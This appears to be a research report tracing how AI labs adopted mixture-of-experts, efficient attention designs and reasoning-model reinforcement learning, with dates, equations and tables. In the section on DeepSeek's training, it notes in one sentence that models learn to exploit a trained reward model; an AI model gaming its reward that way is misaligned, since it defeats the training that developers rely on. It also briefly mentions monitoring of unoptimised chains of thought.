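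The first sign that a rival had used mixture-of-experts in a leading model was a leak. In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, the programmer George Hotz said that the model had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis described 16 experts of about 111 billion, with two in use for each token. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) covers both accounts, which differ on the number of experts but give the same total of about 1.8 trillion parameters. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive referred in a speech to a 1.8-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE", which many people took to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). GPT-4 probably does use mixture-of-experts, but these accounts may all go back to the same few people.

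| Lab | First general-purpose release known to use the design | Months after the 2017 paper | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | 74 | Reported |
| xAI | Grok-1, November 2023 | 82 | Confirmed in March 2024, when xAI released the weights |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeekMoE 16B, January 2024 | 84 | Confirmed |
| Google | Gemini 1.5, February 2024 | 85 | Confirmed |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5-MoE, March 2024 | 86 | Confirmed |
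| Moonshot | Moonlight, February 2025 | 97 | Confirmed |
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | 99 | Confirmed |
| Anthropic | – | – | Unknown |

OpenAI's first confirmed use of mixture-of-experts was in its open-weight gpt-oss family in August 2025, 103 months after the paper. The DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot models in the table were small, and those labs' largest models came later.

If the reports about GPT-4 are right, the time to first rival was 74 months and the time to wide adoption was 86 months. If only confirmed uses count, the figures are 82 and 97 months. Researchers at Meta and Alibaba also trained large experimental mixture-of-experts models in 2021, but neither company used the design for its main language models until years later. If experiments counted too, including Google's, the time to first rival would fall to a little over four years. xAI would then be the fifth lab to use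 the design, after Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, so wide adoption would still have taken 82 months.

The choice of starting point affects the measured delay more. *GShard* showed in June 2020 that the design worked in transformers, which the 2017 paper had not done. The first rival's model came 33 months after *GShard*, and wide adoption came after 45. OpenAI must also have settled on GPT-4's design well before its release. If Buck and Anders are right that pretraining finished seven months before the release, OpenAI had chosen the design within about a year and a half of *Switch Transformers*.

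### Why labs waited

Fedus and colleagues wrote in 2021 that complexity, communication costs and unstable training had hindered the design's adoption. The instability comes partly from the router, which switches abruptly between experts and is sensitive to rounding errors. Training a 32-expert model entirely with 16-bit numbers failed. Training it with 32-bit numbers worked but was about a sixth slower. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router kept training stable at the 16-bit speed. Each lab had to find or copy many small changes like this before it could risk months of computing time on a very large run.

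Mixture-of-experts models were also a poor match for the hardware. Chips work most efficiently on large batches, and a router splits each batch among the experts. With 256 experts and four in use per token, each expert sees on average one sixty-fourth of the tokens. Shazeer and colleagues also noted that a cluster's capacity for arithmetic could be thousands of times its capacity for moving data between chips, which makes sending tokens back and forth slow compared with computing on them.

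For several years, most developers also lacked the software. Lepikhin and colleagues complained that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the standard programs for building neural networks, had little support for splitting up a model efficiently, and that doing it by hand took a lot of work. Google built its solution, GShard, on its own compiler and ran it on its own chips. By the time Mistral released Mixtral, developers outside Google had better tools. MegaBlocks, a set of GPU routines, could handle experts with uneven loads, and Mistral helped add it to vLLM, a popular program for running models.

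Developers also had reason to doubt that the gains would hold for the largest general-purpose models, since the most impressive early results were in translation. As late as January 2023, Patel (2023) wrote in *The AI Brick Wall* that dense models had historically scaled much better than other designs and that Nvidia's chips suited them well. Google had the inventors, the software and the chips, but it still made PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, dense. This is the best evidence that ignorance was not the main obstacle.

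The cost of training dense models gave labs a reason to reconsider mixture-of-experts. Patel estimated that training a dense model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million, and one with ten trillion about $30 billion. The GPT-4 leaks may also have encouraged labs to adopt the design by suggesting that it worked at the largest scale. In the nine months after Hotz's claim, xAI, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba released mixture-of-experts models. Some of these projects probably began before Hotz's claim, though, because training takes months.

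A lab could know about the design and still turn it down, as Meta did. When Hotz described GPT-4's architecture, Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch who worked at Meta, replied that he might have heard the same and that such information was "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud". Thirteen months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as a dense model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites the 2017 paper and explains that Meta decided against the design "to maximize training stability". This was one of the ways Meta tried to manage complexity, and it chose relatively simple post-training methods for similar reasons. Meta had enough chips to supply the extra computation that a simpler model needed.

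DeepSeek had 2,048 GPUs for V3 and much more reason to economise. It reported in December 2024 that the training run had no failures it couldn't recover from. Meta switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4 the following April. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a Google report from that summer, still describes both large transformers and mixture-of-experts models as prone to instability, and attributes part of the new models' gains to better stability.

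### DeepSeek's refinements spread faster

The version of mixture-of-experts that most open-weight developers now use draws heavily on DeepSeek's work. In January 2024, Dai and colleagues proposed two changes. They split each expert into several smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them, which keeps the computation the same but gives the router many more combinations to choose from. Picking 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while picking 8 of 64 allows more than 4 billion. They also had every token use some of the experts, called shared experts, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. Dai and colleagues credit an early version of shared experts to Rajbhandari and colleagues in 2022.

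DeepSeek published a third change in August 2024 and used it in V3 that December. A balancing penalty that is too strong makes a model worse, because it pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them best. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bonus. The router adds this bonus to the expert's score when choosing experts, but not when weighting their outputs in the final sum. After each training step, the bonus falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises slightly for underused ones. DeepSeek calls this balancing without an auxiliary loss, although V3 kept a very small one to prevent extreme imbalance within a single piece of text.

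| Refinement | First public | First listed rival | Listed labs known to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | January 2024 | Alibaba, 2 months | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI, arguably Meta |
| Shared experts | January 2024 (earlier version 2022) | Alibaba, 2 months | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Meta |
| Balancing without an auxiliary loss | August 2024 | Moonshot, 6 months | DeepSeek, Moonshot |

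If Llama 4 counts, small experts reached a fifth lab after 19 months, with gpt-oss in August 2025. Otherwise, the known total is four labs. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists 128 experts for Maverick, the larger model. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a separate paper on the models, each token uses only one of these plus a shared expert, so Maverick gets little of the flexibility DeepSeek sought by making experts smaller.

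These changes were much easier to adopt than the original idea. A lab that already had a working router could try smaller experts mostly by changing the model's dimensions, and DeepSeek published its weights and a detailed account of its engineering. Some developers adopted almost the entire design. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K2 as a scaled-up DeepSeek-V3 and reports that Mistral used the same architecture for Mistral 3 Large. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses about 3% of its trillion parameters for each token.

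Alibaba was more selective. Its Qwen3 models of 2025 had 128 small experts but no shared one, and Li reports that Alibaba balanced the load on the experts across the whole training batch. Alibaba brought the shared expert back later that year in Qwen3-Next. Li concludes that small experts don't depend on shared ones, which may be why labs have treated them as separate choices.

By early 2026 the general design was close to universal among large open-weight models. Of the ten main releases from January and February that Raschka reviewed, eight were mixtures of experts, and the two exceptions had only about 3 billion parameters. The largest included Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, and GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 744 billion. Alibaba has since used the design in much smaller models too, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from April 2026 (cited in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language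 Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, 2026), which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

Much less is public about closed models. Google confirms that Gemini uses mixture-of-experts but not how many experts it has or how large they are, and Anthropic has not confirmed whether its models use it at all. If SemiAnalysis was right about GPT-4, OpenAI was using a few very large experts in 2023. Two years later, its gpt-oss-120b had 128 experts and used four per token. OpenAI may have taken the idea of using many experts from DeepSeek or reached it independently, perhaps earlier, in models whose architecture it has never described.

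## Efficient attention: changes that can be traced through open-weight models

Mixture-of-experts changes the feed-forward half of each transformer layer. The other half, attention, has also changed several times since 2019, mainly because the original design needs too much memory for long conversations. Anyone can read a model's attention design from its open-weight files, so these changes are easier to date than most. One reached a rival's model within two months of publication, while another is known to be used at only two of the eight listed labs after two and a half years, although its inventor published all the details.

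### Attention and the KV cache

For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors called the query, the key and the value. To process a new token, the model compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

output = Σ wⱼ · vⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. Each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, called "heads", each with its own learned matrices. One head might track nearby words while another tracks sentence structure (Raschka, *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*).

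The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the model writes, so it stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Its size per token, in bytes, is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

*Attention Satisfies* (2023) reports that Meta's Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and 64 heads. Each head has size 128 and stores both a key and a value. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, ordinary attention would need a cache of 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes per token, or 2.5 MiB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value and the last 2 is the bytes per number. Meta gave the model only eight key-value heads, which cuts the cache to 327,680 bytes per token, or 320 KiB. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 compressed numbers in each of its 61 layers instead of separate keys and values, so its cache takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token,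 or about 69 KiB.

| Model | Numbers stored per layer per token | Cache per token | Cache for 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, if it had 64 key-value heads | 16,384 | 2.5 MiB | 320 GiB |
| Llama 2 70B, as released with 8 | 2,048 | 320 KiB | 40 GiB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with 8 | 2,048 | 504 KiB | 63 GiB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 576 | 69 KiB | 8.6 GiB |

The last column is hypothetical for Llama 2, which could handle only 4,096 tokens, but it shows why the design matters. A server with eight 80 GiB chips has about 510 GiB of memory left after loading a 70-billion-parameter model. That is enough for one 128K-token conversation with 64 key-value heads, or twelve such conversations with eight heads.

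### Sharing keys and values between heads

The cache also limits speed. A model can process a whole document at once in training, but it has to write text one token at a time, and the chip rereads the entire cache for each token. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) estimates the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic as roughly n/d + 1/b, where n is the number of tokens, d is the width of the model and b is the number of conversations in a batch. Chips can do arithmetic up to about a hundred times faster than they can fetch data, so a ratio near one leaves them mostly idle. A larger batch reduces 1/b but not n/d.

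Noam Shazeer, first author of Google's 2017 mixture-of-experts paper, proposed multi-query attention, in which the heads keep separate queries but share a single set of keys and values. This divides the n/d term by the number of heads. In a small translation model with eight heads, it cut the time for one writing step from 47 milliseconds to 3.9, while the model's score on the standard test fell only from 27.7 to 27.5.

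Google published multi-query attention in November 2019 and used it in PaLM in April 2022, 29 months later. Meta's first LLaMA, released in February 2023, still had ordinary attention. One obstacle was that multi-query attention could make training unstable. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) reports that several mid-sized models were trained with it from scratch, and that all of them had frequent jumps in loss and then failed when fine-tuned on long inputs. The savings probably also seemed less important before chatbots had millions of users, and in a model like LLaMA, which handled only 2,048 tokens at a time.

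In May 2023 Ainslie and colleagues, who worked at Google, published a compromise called grouped-query attention. It divides the heads into groups, and each group shares one set of keys and values. They tested it on T5-XXL, an older Google model, with eight groups:

| Attention design | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (multi-head) | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
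| Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Developers could convert an existing model to grouped-query attention instead of training a new one. Ainslie and colleagues did this by averaging the key and value heads within each group, then continuing training for 5% of the original number of steps.

Meta released Llama 2 with grouped-query attention in July 2023, so the time to first rival was two months, or 44 months counted from Shazeer's paper. The two-month figure almost certainly doesn't measure how fast Meta reacted. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 70B model took 1.7 million GPU-hours to train, which is about five weeks on 2,000 chips, and that the chat version took several more months. The two papers came out only eight weeks apart, so Meta must have chosen the design before Google's paper appeared, even though it cites that paper for the idea. Meta may have seen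 an earlier version, since Ainslie and colleagues mention that Markus Rabe had developed the same method independently and that his code was already in a public Google repository. Meta's engineers could also have thought of the method themselves, as it is a fairly obvious midpoint between two known designs.

Before Meta chose grouped-query attention, Touvron and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models with each type of attention on 150 billion tokens. They found that grouped-query attention did about as well as ordinary attention and slightly better than multi-query on average. Multi-query attention also lost its memory advantage on Meta's servers. Meta split each large model across eight chips and would have had to copy the single shared set of keys and values onto all eight, which takes as much memory as having eight sets. Meta used grouped-query attention only in its two largest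 Llama 2 models, but Llama 3 models of every size have eight key-value heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

Within a year, other labs had released open-weight models that use grouped-query attention: DeepSeek in November 2023 (its 67B model), xAI in March 2024 (Grok-1), Alibaba in April (Qwen1.5-32B) and Google itself in June (Gemma 2). Google was the fifth listed lab to release such a model, so the time to wide adoption was 13 months. OpenAI's use became public only with gpt-oss in August 2025.

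### FlashAttention spread as free code

In May 2022, Tri Dao, then at Stanford University, and his colleagues published *FlashAttention*, a different kind of improvement. It changes the order in which a chip calculates attention, but the result is the same apart from rounding.

Standard code computes a score for every pair of tokens, writes the whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory, and reads it back to calculate the weights. For 8,192 tokens that table has 67 million entries per head, which takes 8 GiB for a layer with 64 heads. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes how FlashAttention avoids this:

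1. It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the chip's fast on-board memory.
2. It loads a few blocks at a time, and calculates their scores and their contribution to the output there.
3. It corrects the running total as new blocks arrive, so that the weights still add up to one at the end.

The full table is never stored in main memory, so memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The arithmetic still grows with the square. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the speed-up at two to three times over standard PyTorch code. Many earlier methods for speeding up attention approximated the result to reduce arithmetic, but they often ran no faster because they did not account for the time spent moving data.

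Dao's group released the FlashAttention code for Nvidia GPUs, and PyTorch included it in version 2.0 in March 2023, ten months after the paper. Developers using PyTorch could then use it by calling a standard function, without understanding the method or risking a worse model. By contrast, a lab that switched to grouped-query attention had to retrain its model and check that quality had not dropped.

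Each lab's adoption of FlashAttention is impossible to date because the trained parameters don't show which code computed the attention. The best available date is its release in PyTorch, which applies only to developers who use PyTorch on suitable chips. Google trains on its own chips and would have needed its own version.

### DeepSeek's compressed cache

In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its V2 model. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by storing fewer keys and values, whereas latent attention stores a compressed version from which the model can rebuild a separate key and value for every head. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the equations, which in simplified form are:

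- c = W_down · h, which compresses the token's vector h to 512 numbers
- kᵢ = W_key,i · c and vᵢ = W_value,i · c, which rebuild the key and value for head i

The model learns all of these matrices in training. For each token, it caches only c and a 64-number key that records the token's position and is shared by all the heads, which gives the 576 numbers per layer in the calculation above. V3 has 128 heads of size 128, so ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per layer, 57 times as many. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which use grouped-query attention, need 4.7 and 7.3 times as much cache per token as V3, respectively.

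DeepSeek also had evidence that its design gave better results. In its tests for V2, latent attention matched or beat ordinary attention, while grouped-query attention did worse. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) repeats this ranking without testing it again. Meta had found almost no loss from grouped-query attention in its own experiments, so a lab that trusted Meta's result had much less reason to switch than one that trusted DeepSeek's.

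Moonshot was the first listed rival to use latent attention, in its small Moonlight model of February 2025, nine months after DeepSeek's V2. It first used the design in a large model with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Mistral adopted it in Mistral Large 3 that December. In February 2026, according to Raschka, Z.ai switched from grouped-query attention to DeepSeek's design in GLM-5, and Ant Group used it in Ling 2.5. In early December 2026, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted latent attention or a close variant in 36 of 138 model descriptions, including models from Tencent, Baidu and the Russian GigaChat project. It counted grouped-query attention and its relatives in 96.

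DeepSeek and Moonshot are still the only two of the eight listed labs known to use latent attention, 31 months after its publication. Alibaba, Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all released open-weight models since then, but none of those in Raschka's count uses it. These labs could read the equations, download the weights and run the code, so lack of access can't explain their choice.

Raschka gives a more likely reason, which is that latent attention is harder to implement, tune and serve. Colleagues told him that it works well only in large models, and that below about 100 billion parameters grouped-query attention is easier to get right. The Indian company Sarvam seems to have reached the same conclusion. In March 2026 it released a 30-billion-parameter model with grouped-query attention and a 105-billion-parameter one with latent attention, so its engineers could build either. Size can't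 be the whole explanation, though, because Moonshot has used latent attention in models of 16 and 48 billion parameters, while Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion, doesn't use it.

### Reading fewer tokens

A smaller cache still grows with every token, and in all the designs above the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. The simplest way to reduce this work is a sliding window, in which some layers attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Google's Gemma 2 alternated such layers with full ones and used a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 had five windowed layers for every full one and cut the window to 1,024, and Google found only a slight loss in quality in its tests. OpenAI had used layers with restricted attention years earlier, in GPT-3.

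DeepSeek has tried to let the model choose which tokens to read. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), published that February, combines compressed summaries of blocks of text with a selection of individual tokens. A model trained this way from the start did as well as one with full attention and ran much faster on texts of 64,000 tokens. However, DeepSeek's next flagship to use sparse attention had a simpler design, which the company released in September 2025 in an experimental model and described more fully that December in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small component called the lightning indexer scores each earlier token s for the current token t:

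score(t, s) = Σ wₜ,ⱼ · ReLU(qₜ,ⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over a few small indexer heads, w is a weight for each head, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then applies full attention only to the tokens with the highest scores. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that this reduces the main computation for a text of length L from L² to L × k, where k is the number of tokens kept. DeepSeek keeps 2,048, so in a text of 128K tokens the main attention step covers one sixty-fourth of them. The indexer still has to score every token, but it uses much shorter vectors. The cache doesn't shrink, because any token might be needed later.

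DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model by continuing its training, and changed nothing else in the architecture. It also published code "to specify the details unambiguously", which helps because equations often leave out choices that affect whether a method works. Z.ai used the design in GLM-5 five months after the experimental release. The first listed rival was Moonshot, with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, 14 months after that release. Raschka found the design in 14 of his 138 entries.

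Several other developers have built variants instead of copying the design. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a learned indexer to select small blocks of tokens. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) builds on DeepSeek's indexer, and the resulting model reuses each selection in a second attention layer to reduce computation. StepFun has combined an indexer with grouped-query attention. Three listed labs use the technique if all of these versions count, or two if only DeepSeek's exact version does.

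### Replacing the cache with a running summary

Linear attention goes further and replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. In Gated DeltaNet, a design that academic and Nvidia researchers published in December 2024, this memory is a matrix S that each token updates:

Sₜ = αₜ · Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, α controls how much of the old memory is kept, and β controls how strongly the new key and value overwrite what the memory held for that key. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is. But a memory of fixed size can't hold everything, and these layers are worse at retrieving exact details from far back, so developers mix them with ordinary attention layers.

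Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. Raschka considers it the first prominent model close to flagship level with such a mix. A month later, Moonshot released Kimi Linear with the same three-to-one ratio, finer control over forgetting, and latent attention in the remaining layers. A month is too short for Moonshot to have copied Qwen3-Next and trained a model. The two labs drew on the same published research, and Moonshot also had a personal link to it. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) lists Songlin Yang, first author of the Gated DeltaNet paper, as an author of *Kimi Linear*.

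Both labs later moved the approach into their main models, Alibaba with Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Moonshot with Kimi K3 that July. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), K3 has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 latent-attention layers and accepts a million tokens. If each latent-attention layer stores as much as one of DeepSeek-V3's, the cache needs 27 KiB per token, or about 27 GiB for a million tokens. Llama 2 70B would have needed 2.5 TiB for the same length if it had used 64 key-value heads.

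The newest large open-weight models combine these methods in different ways:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | Variant of latent attention with compressed and sparse layers |
| Kimi K3 | July | Linear and latent |
| Mistral Large 4 | October | Latent, with DeepSeek's indexer |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Linear and latent, with DeepSeek's indexer |
| Amazon Ergo | December | Grouped-query, with sliding windows |

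Amazon's choice is notable because Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, well within the range where latent attention is supposed to help. Ergo's attention design uses two ideas that were both public by May 2023. The less conventional Kimi K3.1 Pro is the stronger model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 64 days behind the closed leaders at release, compared with 175 for Ergo. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to their attention designs.

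### Techniques that labs tried and dropped

The Chinese company MiniMax built its M1 model of June 2025 around lightning attention, a simpler form of linear attention (M1 report, cited in *HydraHead*, 2026). Four months later it released M2 with full attention in every layer. MiniMax explained that the more efficient design had done worse on multi-step reasoning problems at larger scale, and that the software for running it was immature. It kept full attention with grouped queries through M2.7, then introduced its own form of sparse attention in M3.

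MiniMax had more experience with linear attention than almost anyone, but someone who looked only at M2 might have concluded that it was behind. Other labs judged the same evidence differently. On 12 February 2026 MiniMax released M2.5 with plain grouped-query attention, and four days later Ant Group released Ling 2.5 with lightning attention in most layers. At a length of 32,000 tokens, Ling 2.5 produced text 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2, a model of the same size. This doesn't show which company was right, because MiniMax had disputed only the quality of linear attention, not its speed.

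Moonshot published its own block-based sparse attention method, MoBA, in February 2025, within days of *Native Sparse Attention*. None of the Moonshot models in Raschka's count uses MoBA, and K3.1 Pro uses DeepSeek's indexer instead. Moonshot adopted the indexer about seven months after DeepSeek had replaced it in its own flagship, V4, with a different combination of methods. A count of the labs using a technique at a given time can therefore miss labs that have tried it and found something better.

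### What the files show, and what remains unknown about closed models

An open-weight release normally includes a short configuration file listing the number of layers, heads and key-value heads, because software can't load the parameters without it. Latent attention adds a compression size to this file, and an indexer adds its own matrices to the parameters. A developer can't easily misreport these details, because a model with the wrong settings would fail to load or produce nonsense. In *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka bases his model descriptions on these files and on technical reports, estimates cache size where the configuration allows it, and leaves a field blank when information is missing.

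His gallery has no entries for Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 models. Customers can only use these models over the internet, so they can't inspect their weights. They can measure price, speed and maximum input length, but these don't identify a design. A low price for long documents might come from latent attention, sliding windows, linear layers or newer chips, or the company might be accepting a loss. The counts for latent, sparse and linear attention are therefore minimums, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could be using any of the three.

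OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, both smaller open-weight models, combine grouped-query attention with sliding windows. This shows that the two companies can use these methods, but not that they use them in GPT-6 or Gemini 4. A company that wanted to protect its best design would have good reason to leave it out of an open-weight model. Anthropic has no entry in the gallery, so there is no smaller model from which to guess how Claude's attention works.

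## Reasoning-model training: from OpenAI's o1 to its rivals

A model's files show its architecture but not how its developer trained it, so outsiders have to use announcements, papers and leaks to date a training method. The best-documented case is the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. DeepSeek released a similar model 69 days later, and by 20 January 2025 five of the eight listed labs had released one.

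### How the training works

OpenAI has never published its recipe. The clearest account of a working method comes from DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with V3's pretrained base model and trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by repeating five steps:

1. Give the model a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem with one numerical solution or a programming task with tests.
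2. Have the model write 16 separate answers, each with its reasoning first.
3. Score every answer by fixed rules, with one reward for being correct and another for keeping to the required format.
4. Compare each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
5. Adjust the parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Each round used 32 questions and therefore 512 answers. DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds, so R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million of its own attempts.

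The comparison in step 4 gives the algorithm its name, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It turns each reward r into a score called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

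In step 5, the algorithm divides an answer's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training tries to maximize the result. GRPO limits how much the model gains from moving the ratio far from 1, and subtracts a small penalty if the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The older standard algorithm, PPO, works similarly but needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

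R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of how to check a solution, but its answers grew longer, it began to go back over its mistakes, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. It may have learned some of this behavior in pretraining, since DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's data contained a good deal of mathematical reasoning and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start, a round of ordinary fine-tuning that included writing tasks, and a second stage of reinforcement learning.

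DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before OpenAI released o1, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and the gains then were modest.

| | DeepSeekMath-RL (February 2024) | R1-Zero (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion |
| Source of the reward | A trained reward model | Fixed rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
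| Effect of the training | 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH | 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME |

The two tests differ, so the last row is only a rough comparison. DeepSeek dropped the trained reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit one during training. Otherwise, it used nearly the same equation in both projects. In early 2024, DeepSeek therefore had the algorithm but no evidence that it would keep working with a much stronger base model and answers thirty times as long.

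### Ten months of rumours

The first press report of OpenAI's project was Reuters' *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), published on 23 November 2023, just after the company's board had fired and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. It described a project called Q*, which could solve maths problems at grade-school level and which some staff considered a possible breakthrough. Reuters couldn't verify this, and its sources didn't explain the method. Rumours of a major advance had spread widely before the firing, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

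Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) gave a better clue the following July. Strawberry was the new name for Q*. One source said it involved a special form of post-training and resembled STaR, a method Stanford researchers published in 2022, in which a model improves by repeatedly generating its own training data. Reuters also reported that OpenAI kept the details of Strawberry secret from most of its own staff.

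Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from the Q* report to the release of o1-preview. Some version of the method must have worked for at least that long, but OpenAI didn't have a finished model for all of that time and probably spent much of it on development. Q* could do only grade-school maths, and Reuters' source still called Strawberry a work in progress in mid-2024. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* dates the breakthrough to 2023 and describes how researchers then had to persuade the company to divert people and GPUs to build o1.

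The starting date is also debatable. If the Q* report counts as the first public sign, OpenAI may have kept the method secret for only a few weeks, and the first rival took 12 months to follow instead of two. The delays below run from o1-preview because a rival's engineer could have learned almost nothing from the Q* report.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and what outsiders could infer

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement for o1, said the company had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning to think using a chain of thought. Two charts showed accuracy on AIME rising steadily, one with more computation during training and the other with more computation per answer. The full version of o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. OpenAI also published the model's reasoning for several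 sample problems.

OpenAI didn't name the algorithm it used to train o1, explain where the rewards came from, describe the training questions or give the model's size. It hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor reasoning that hadn't been trained to look acceptable, and "competitive advantage".

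The charts still revealed that the gains continued as spending rose, which was the most expensive fact to discover. A lab deciding whether to commit thousands of chips to reinforcement learning no longer had to find this out for itself.

OpenAI's o1 had improved most in maths and programming, while human raters didn't prefer it on some writing tasks. *o1 a technical primer*, a long post on the Alignment Forum, took this as a sign that OpenAI had trained it largely on problems with checkable answers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in a talk that while his team was planning how to teach the model to correct itself, the model began doing so unprompted. This suggested to rivals that they didn't need to build in self-correction by hand. His colleague Hunter Lightman said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer* that a model trained with the new method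 outscored all of OpenAI's specialised maths systems and started to backtrack when it got stuck.

None of this identified the recipe. The primer describes four possibilities that fitted the evidence:

- OpenAI might have generated many attempts and trained the model only on the successful ones.
- It might have scored each step of the reasoning, so that the model earned rewards along the way.
- It might have used a search procedure, like the one in Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo, to find good reasoning for the model to imitate.
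- It might have spliced failed and successful attempts together into a single text that contained its own correction.

Sasha Rush, a computer scientist whose analysis the primer follows, thought that scoring each step was the most likely method behind o1. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a simpler method that scored only the finished answer. Outsiders had worked out the ingredients but mostly expected a more complicated way of combining them. DeepSeek's success doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1, since more than one of these methods might work.

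### The followers in order

DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024 and claimed that it performed as well as o1-preview on two maths tests. Alibaba's first reasoning model, QwQ, followed a week later. Willison (2024) called it clearly inspired by o1 in *QwQ*, a post on his programming blog. Google's Jeff Dean announced Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Google unveils Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*.

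| Developer | First reasoning model (and DeepSeek's full release) | Date | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 2.5 |
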